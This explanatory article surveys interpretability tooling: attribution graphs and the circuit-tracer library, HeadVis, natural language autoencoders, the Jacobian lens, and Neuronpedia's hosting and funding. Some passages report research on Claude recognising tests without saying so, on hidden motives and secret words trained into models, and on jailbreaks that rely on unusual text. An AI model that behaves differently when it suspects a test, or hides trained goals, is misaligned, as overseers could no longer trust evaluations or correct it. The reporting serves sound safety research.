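Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature. The method is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, who also held attention fixed, but it extends to features that write to several layers.

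For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 10. An attention head at the last word gives half its attention to "Dallas", and the vector it copies activates a "Texas" feature by 0.8 per unit. The link's weight is then 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. The links into a feature add up to its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold. Some links come from error nodes, which represent the corrections the researchers added back.

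A small graph might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Node | Inputs | Share of total input |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 10 from the word "Dallas" | 1 |
| "Texas" feature | 4 from the "Dallas" feature, 1 from an error node | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 5 from the word "capital" | 1 |
| The answer "Austin" | 6 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 1 from an error node | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |

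To find a word's influence on the answer, the program multiplies the shares along each path. "Dallas" has an influence of 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "capital" has 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Together they make 0.78, which is the graph's replacement score: the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the answer without involving an error node. For a large graph, the program puts all the shares into a matrix $A$ and adds up paths of every length:

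$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

It then prunes the graph's least influential nodes and links. The default settings keep nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the links.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

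The finished graph describes the corrected copy, and the original model may work differently. As a last step, researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

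The graph showed a two-step path. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital. Both groups then supported "Austin". There was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The researchers tested the two-step path by changing features in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals |
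| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened and "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude gave answers that weren't capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Claude answered "Sacramento" |

Anthropic's researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The best evidence for the two-step path is that Claude named California's capital when they replaced the Texas features with the California ones. If Claude had memorised the sentence, that replacement should not have produced California's capital.

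The changes in other features are weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer automatically match the graph's direct links. They therefore give the most weight to changes in Claude's answers.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's examples are successes, and even those show only a small part of what the model does.

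Some graphs fail because the CLT reproduces the MLPs poorly. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and the error tends to be higher on unusual text. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety research because many jailbreaks rely on unusual text.

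Other graphs fail because the method holds attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why Claude attended to that word, which is that it also came after "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War had the same problem. It traced Claude's answer to the letter B in the question, but not to any knowledge that B, 1945, was correct.

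The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that these features are off and what suppressed them. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which ones matter.

Finally, the corrected copy can reach the right answer through different steps from the original. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a few neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

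### How the public library came about

Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025. Two Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote it. Their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who were lead authors on the two March papers. Decode Research built the web interface under Johnny Lin, with Curt Tigges as science lead. The library's own graph viewer is the one from Anthropic's papers, and Anthropic had already published the viewer's code.

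The first version covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma transcoders came from Gemma Scope, so the team didn't have to train anything to offer that model. Anthropic also spent a lot of time helping other organisations implement the method, according to Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025).

Interest was strongest at the start. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), Neuronpedia reported on 13 June that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on its site. By early August the total was just over 7,000. These figures don't include graphs that people made on their own computers.

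EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released its own version of the method in a library called Attribute, and the interpretability company Goodfire built one for internal use. Anthropic had described the method in enough detail that neither group had to wait for its code.

### The library's tests and size limit

Hanna and colleagues tested the library by repeating two of Anthropic's experiments on Gemma 2 2B. For the Dallas prompt, they used a CLT with 2.5 million features and found a group of them that represented Texas. They multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and raised the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent.

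The second test used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). Gemma normally continued in Spanish, with "baloncesto" (basketball), but it continued in English when the researchers suppressed its features for Spanish. These tests show that the library works and that two of the findings on Claude also hold for a small open model. They don't show how often the graphs are useful on Gemma, because the researchers chose prompts that had already worked well on Claude.

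Hanna and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools of this kind had reached only 2 billion. Memory is one constraint, since the library is designed for models that fit on one GPU. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoder weights on disk and loads only the ones needed. Gemma 2 2B runs on a free Google Colab GPU, while the larger models need up to 40 GB of memory. Longer prompts also need more memory because they activate more features. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens.

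The other constraint is the supply of transcoders, because the library needs them for every MLP in the model. Hanna and colleagues trained sets for the dense Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 billion was also the largest size they tested. More transcoders have become available since then, and the package's PyPI page lists sets for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

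### The joint review of August 2025

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research reviewed the method in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, published in August 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote the introduction, and others covered replications, limitations and engineering. Four teams shared the work of training and comparing 11 types of transcoder, which would have been slow for one team.

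CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically higher. That helps groups with little computing power, because they can train per-layer transcoders a few layers at a time, while a CLT has to train on all layers at once. Saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 TB, so the joint review recommends that most researchers keep only a small, regularly refreshed sample of activations.

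Later work has also found small differences. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. Its own cross-layer design had the highest replacement score but beat per-layer TopK by only 0.04 when both used 360 features per token.

The joint review also found that more accurate transcoders don't always make better graphs. Adding a skip term to GPT-2's transcoders, as in many of Gemma Scope 2's, reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-2's transcoders further so that the whole replacement model would predict text more like the original. The difference between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A high replacement score, which means that little of the graph's influence comes from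 error nodes, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the replacement model behaves like the original.

Some researchers question whether transcoders are needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers could sometimes skip training transcoders and trace the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues had tried using only the most active neurons and found them substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on all their measures.

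Even a graph without errors covers only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not its general method for adding two numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and use trigonometry to add them. Attribution graphs show separate features for combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, rather than a helix. The joint review suggests that transcoders can break up such a geometric structure because training rewards them for preserving information, not shape.

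### Extending the graphs to attention

In 2025, Anthropic used its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, to publish its own way of including attention in the graphs. At the time of the joint review, nobody had reproduced this method on an open model.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in China developed another approach, now publicly available, that replaces each attention layer with a component called Lorsa (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). A model may spread one task over several attention heads, much as it spreads one concept over several neurons. Lorsa is meant to split the layer into units that each do one recognisable thing. The 2025 version of the paper combined Lorsa with transcoders on a two-layer model. The resulting graph explained induction, the kind of copying in the "Aunt Sally"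 example, but the model was too small to do anything much more interesting.

OpenMOSS has since applied the approach to Qwen3 1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate these graphs. When a user selects an attention unit, the site lists the pairs of features that made the unit attend from one word to another. Anthropic's original graphs didn't include this information. So far the site offers it for only one small model.

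Researchers can also change the model to make its attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 until most of its attention connections had no effect, and used circuit-tracer to check the transcoders. The study compared ten graphs from the retrained model with graphs from ordinary GPT-2. The retrained model needed about one-sixteenth as many pairs of words and fewer than a third as many attention heads to account for 90 per cent of the attention effects between features. This makes the retrained model easier to understand, but ordinary GPT-2 may work differently.

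### New models and upkeep

Hanna has continued to develop circuit-tracer since the fellowship project. Decode Research's *Releases* lists six releases between August 2025 and April 2026, the first of which added support for CLTs.

In January 2026 the library added nnsight as a second engine. Before that, the library could load only models that TransformerLens supported. With nnsight it can load any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, though someone still has to train transcoders for the model and, if its architecture is new, write a short file that identifies its parts. At release, the nnsight engine was slower at interventions than the TransformerLens engine. The same release added support for Gemma Scope 2, and Hanna's Hugging Face account hosts the files that make Google's transcoders work with the library.

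Within a week, a fix corrected how the library calculated error nodes for transcoders with a skip term. The library had left that term out, so its graphs for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 1B overstated how much the transcoders missed.

Outside contributors have written some of the new features. One of these features lets researchers trace the difference between two possible answers, for example to investigate why a model preferred "Austin" to "Houston". Zheng Zhao helped add support for Meta's TopK transcoders for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

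The library officially became part of Decode Research in February 2026. Hanna and Decode's staff now do most of the visible upkeep, with help from these contributors. The release notes list the people who did the work but not who pays for it.

### The public tool and Anthropic's own

The public library uses the same algorithm as Anthropic's March 2025 study. The main differences are in the models and the transcoders:

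| | Anthropic's study | Public tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | CLT with 30 million features | CLTs for a few models, the largest listed with 2.5 million features; per-layer transcoders for most others |
| Attention | Held fixed; Anthropic extended the method later in 2025 | Held fixed, except in OpenMOSS's graphs for Qwen3 1.7B |

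A small model limits what researchers can discover, however good the software is. According to the joint review, behaviours and mechanisms in the open models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could, for example, plan a rhyme before writing the line of poetry that ends with it.

Neuronpedia displays the Haiku graphs from Anthropic's papers, but outsiders can't generate new ones because they don't have Claude's weights. The graphs also describe a model from October 2024. To test whether a result applies beyond Claude, outside researchers have to look for the same behaviour in an open model, as Hanna and colleagues did with the Dallas prompt.

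## Anthropic's 2026 research code: HeadVis, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic published code for three more interpretability methods. It said from the start that it would not maintain the code for two of them. Anthropic developed all three on Claude, but they also work on open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts versions that people can use in a browser.

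A smaller release, on the Assistant Axis, came first, in January. The axis is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant persona. "Activation capping" stops the activations from drifting too far along it. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, introduced a demo that compares ordinary Llama 70B with a capped version. They describe the capped model as better at avoiding harmful and sycophantic answers, though still breakable.

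### HeadVis

HeadVis is a visual tool for studying why an attention head attends to one word and not another, an explanation that attribution graphs usually leave out. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) designed it to show what a head does across a whole dataset, because a head often does more than the task for which researchers first noticed it.

The user picks a head from a scatter plot, for example one that scores highly on repeating earlier text. HeadVis then displays the texts on which that head attends most strongly, and hovering over a word reveals which earlier words the head reads from. If the model has an SAE or transcoder, the tool can also split the attention between two words into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score that determines how much one token attends to an earlier one is

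$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z'_j\, (d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the later token, $z'_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the earlier one, the $d$'s are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. In one poem, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was matching rhymes and then copying the line break forward.

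Another head was already known to measure the width of a line of text. Using HeadVis, the researchers found that it also links the two parts of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". But when they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't been able to see in the displays.

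A third head attended between place names, at first for no clear reason. Luger and colleagues tried sentences of their own and began to suspect that it picks out the place that doesn't belong. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This is good evidence for one mechanism, but many of the head's examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit it.

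The public release contains the display and a specification for everything behind it. Two files, one that computes the attention data and one that handles live requests, are only skeletons. In *headvis*, Anthropic suggests giving them to Claude Code, its coding agent, along with the name of a model and a dataset. The display works with any correctly formatted data, even if the numbers are wrong, so users still have to check what the agent wrote. Users also have to build some functions themselves, including the ability to type in new sentences, which was crucial for the odd-one-out head.

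By 9 June 2026, Neuronpedia had produced HeadVis displays for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models and made the data free to download (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### Natural language autoencoders

SAE features and attention displays both need interpreting. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description in English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

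1. The original model reads a text, and the program saves the activation $h$ at one token in a middle-to-late layer.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of a token in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. It has just the layers up to the one that $h$ came from.
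4. The program computes the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$. It trains the reconstructor to reduce the error directly, and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small one.

In an SAE the code is a list of numbers, but here it is text. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

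where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

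To test whether an explanation reflected something the model used, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation of Claude's activation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor to get two vectors, then added the difference between them to Claude's own activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time.

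Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the user not being a native English speaker. This led the team to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

NLAs also suggested that Claude often recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. In a separate exercise, an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools.

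### How far to trust the explanations

NLA explanations can contain false claims. One explanation of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the general theme of the text, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. False statements about what the model was planning are much harder to catch than false quotations, which a reader can check against the prompt.

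The training doesn't directly reward truth. An explanation scores well if the reconstructor can use it, even if a human would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Chalnev, who independently invented much the same method, found that explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as proof that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

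Zhang and Turner tested the effect of the starting summaries by changing only those. They trained one NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from entirely implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as the normal NLAs, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true, and Claude's summaries may account for much of the explanations' plausibility.

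*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a similar objection to the results on test awareness. Anthropic had checked those results by making prompts more realistic, which lowered the measured awareness as expected. The paper accepts that something inside Claude tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argues that a description can identify that state without describing it correctly, so "Claude believes this is a test" needs further evidence.

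Later studies have started to build better tests, with known answers that Anthropic's audits of Claude mostly lack. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks whether an NLA for Qwen3 8B can recover facts that the model may have worked out but wouldn't normally state, such as the native language of someone writing in English. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave the verbalizer the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

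### Trained autoencoders and new ones

Anthropic's team released its training code and trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. With the trained weights, users can avoid training an NLA themselves, which requires running reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. The smallest Qwen version has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.752 on its training data, according to the model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. The largest released NLA is for Llama 3.3 70B.

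Neuronpedia runs the Gemma 3 27B and Llama 70B versions for free. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, set a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a maximum of 1,920 activations an hour. That is enough for close reading but not for monitoring. The method would be slow even without the limit, because a verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token conversation would take several hundred thousand tokens.

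The code for NLAs is more open to outsiders than HeadVis's. It sits in an account called kitft, which apparently belongs to Kit Fraser-Taliente. Lin and Chanin invited people to submit improvements to the code and asked for new NLAs to host. Andy Xu trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia found the NLA workable for simple concepts but not for poetry planning. Caleb DeLeeuw trained experimental NLAs for Google's Gemma 4 E2B on a consumer GPU with 4 GB of memory. AlexWortega adapted the released code to another small model in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*.

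### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is much cheaper and gives a list of words instead of paragraphs. It builds on the logit lens, an older technique that treats a residual stream vector from the middle of the model as if it had already reached the end:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This works only if a direction means the same thing in layer $\ell$ as it does in the final layer, and in earlier layers it often doesn't.

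Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add a matrix that translates between the two:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; u \ge t}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The derivative is a Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry measures how fast one number in the final vector at position $u$ changes with one number in the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The team averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later positions. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, then $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

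Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the vocabulary has two words, "spider" with the row $(1, 0)$ in $W_U$ and "leg" with the row $(0, 1)$. The activation is $h = (1, 3)$, and the later layers on average turn a vector $(a, b)$ into $(2b, a)$. Without the rescaling and softmax, the scores are:

| Lens | Vector after translation | "spider" | "leg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens ($J$ is the identity) | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
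| J-lens | (6, 1) | 6 | 1 |

In Neuronpedia's introductory example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the J-lens shows "spiders" at the top of its list partway through.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to say from how it uses a concept on one occasion. If a push in some direction favours "spider" on one prompt and counts against it equally on another, the two effects cancel. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* and show that the lens favours directions with large, consistent effects on later processing. They take no position on whether those directions form a "global workspace", a term Gurnee and colleagues borrow from a theory of consciousness for a shared store of information that many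 processes can use.

In safety tests on Claude, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model appeared to recognise a test. Suppressing those representations sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

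### Replications and an invited review

Anthropic asked an outside researcher who audits Google's Gemini models for a public review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which separates four claims. The reviewer was convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens finds it better than the logit lens does. The most persuasive experiments changed the model's answer by changing an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. One such concept is France, in a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne.

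The reviewer was only partly convinced that the lens would be useful in practice, and expected many false positives. They recommended it more for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them, and gave no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

The reviewer's team also reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. When that model processed ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and early tests suggested that these tokens help the model work out the context. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that each represent a whole phrase, so the lens may identify concepts in Qwen that it would miss in a model with mostly English tokens.

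A self-described beginner compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens recovered GPT-2's next token from each layer. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. The tester had confirmed that the code matched the logit lens exactly when $J$ was the identity, so a simple mistake in that part of the code is unlikely.

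This result is a reason to be cautious about using the J-lens on GPT-2, but it is weak evidence about larger models, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The main measure also rewarded finding the next token, while the J-lens is most interesting when it finds a concept that doesn't appear in the model's later output.

### Lenses for other models, and better ones

Fitting a J-lens requires computing derivatives but no training, and far fewer than 1,000 prompts can be enough. According to Anthropic's instructions for *jacobian-lens*, a lens fitted on about 100 prompts is usable, and the reviewer found that 10 worked well. By 10 July, days after the launch, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and was asking people to contribute more.

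Some people needed only a laptop to work with the Jacobian lens. According to the *jspace-lenses* page, fitting a lens for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took one night, using 40 prompts at about nine minutes each. *JLence* is a version for Macs that its developer wrote from the published description, without Anthropic's code. It works with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters.

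Others have tried to improve the method. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes averaging only the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives and treating the rest as noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* computes the derivatives with some quantities held constant, including the factor by which the model rescales each vector, to stop errors from building up as the calculation moves back through the layers.

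On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. On nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, which suggests the readings at earlier layers are real. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size. In October, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced another version, the J++ Lens, as a "Better Jacobian Lens".

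### Publishing without upkeep

The three main releases came with different terms and left different jobs to outsiders:

| Code | Upkeep and contributions | Main work left to others |
|---|---|---|
| HeadVis | Not maintained, closed to contributions | Computing the attention data and running a server |
| Natural language autoencoders | Neuronpedia invites improvements to the public code | Training a pair for each new model |
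| Jacobian lens | Not maintained, closed to contributions | Fitting a lens for each new model |

By releasing its research code as it stood, Anthropic gave outsiders much quicker access than if it had waited until it had a finished product and staff to support it, or had published only a description, as it did with Garcon in 2021. Outsiders could test the J-lens on their own models within days and report problems that might not have shown up in a study of Claude alone.

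Lack of upkeep matters least for the J-lens, because its formula is short enough for a competent programmer to reimplement and a fitted lens stays valid as long as the model's weights don't change. HeadVis takes more work to extend. Neuronpedia has already processed 37 models, but a researcher using a different one has to produce and check the data. NLAs are the hardest to extend, because every new model needs its own pair and a good pair takes a lot of compute.

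Closing a repository to contributions also means that improvements end up elsewhere. The R-lens, for example, is in separate files that don't come with Anthropic's code. Anthropic also hasn't promised to fix its code if a Hugging Face update breaks it. The J-lens code has an Apache 2.0 licence, so another group could copy it and maintain the copy, but would have to find the money and staff to do so.

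## Neuronpedia and SAELens, the nonprofit platform that hosts the labs' tools

Neuronpedia is a free website for examining the internals of open-weight models. It hosts the browser versions of Anthropic's circuit tracer, natural language autoencoders and Jacobian lens. The site belongs to Decode Research, a small nonprofit that also develops SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The labs supply much of what the site displays, while Decode builds the pages, runs the servers and finds donors to pay for them.

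### From a guessing game to a research service

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy company, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team to build an online game in which players wrote down what they thought each neuron responded to. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

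The game helped with only one narrow research question. In early 2024, under Joseph Bloom's direction, Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site for interpretability researchers. Bloom had just trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which gave the site about 295,000 feature pages.

Decode's staff has changed since then. A funding request from the time of the first Gemma Scope names Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges. Sharkey and colleagues still listed Bloom under Decode in January 2025, but he and Tigges have left. David Chanin, who had researched feature absorption, joined later and now develops SAELens. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) calls Lin the site's primary contributor and names Ashgro Inc. as Decode's fiscal sponsor, which receives donations on Decode's behalf.

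### Funders

The grants with known amounts are modest, adding up to about $160,000. Lin's first donors gave $2,500 through Manifund, and he received $25,000 from another source. The Long-Term Future Fund later supported the site. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for Decode from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list Decode.

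Neuronpedia also thanks Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects, on its home page. The page lists no amounts, so the total could be several times higher. Anthropic is the only frontier lab on the list, and the page doesn't specify whether it gave money, computing credits or something else. Modal, a cloud company, donated the computing for two of Decode's own SAEs.

Neel Nanda also asked Chanin to apply for a grant for SAELens and then funded it in full through Manifund, partly because Tigges' departure had left Decode without an experienced researcher.

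Some of this support is unlikely to continue. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. By 2024 it had already raised its bar for interpretability grants because other organisations had begun to fund and hire in the field (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*).

### From a set of weights to a page for each feature

A released SAE is a set of large matrices with no explanation of what any feature means. In one of Gemma Scope 2's SAEs, for example, feature 1430 is a list of 5,376 numbers, a direction in the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B's chat version at layer 53. Neuronpedia turns it into a readable page in several steps:

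1. Decode runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and stores the passages on which each feature is most active. For feature 1430 it used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens each, from two collections of conversations with chatbots.
2. A program works out which next tokens the feature makes more likely.
3. A language model looks at this evidence and writes a label. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, wrote "URLs starting with `://www`".
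4. A language model can then score the label by predicting the feature's activity from the label alone. Nobody had done this for feature 1430, so its page shows "No Scores".

The amount of text matters most for rare features. The passages for feature 1430 contain about 122 million tokens. For a feature with a label about types of engines, in an older SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, Decode used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. A feature that is active once in a million tokens would have about 122 examples in the larger collection and only three in the smaller one, too few to see a pattern.

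The scoring follows OpenAI's method for neurons. Suppose feature 1430 is active only on the token `://www`, and the scoring model tries two labels on a short text. The numbers are invented.

| | see | http | ://www | . | bbc | Correlation with real activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "URLs starting with ://www" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.79 |
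| Predicted from "the characters ://www" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first label loses points because the scoring model predicts from it that the feature is active on the whole link. A reader could make the same mistake, so it matters when a score is missing.

A score can also be too high. Neuronpedia's original scorer used only the strongest known examples, and Lin wrote in 2023 that it didn't recalculate a score when someone found a stronger example. EleutherAI has published an open labelling program with five other scoring techniques, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

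### How much the labels depend on the labeller

Labels for the same feature can differ a lot. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "lens". A user then used OpenAI's o4-mini, with a different prompt, to label it again. The new label was a full sentence about camera equipment, including words like "aperture". Someone looking for a feature about photography might dismiss the first label and accept the second.

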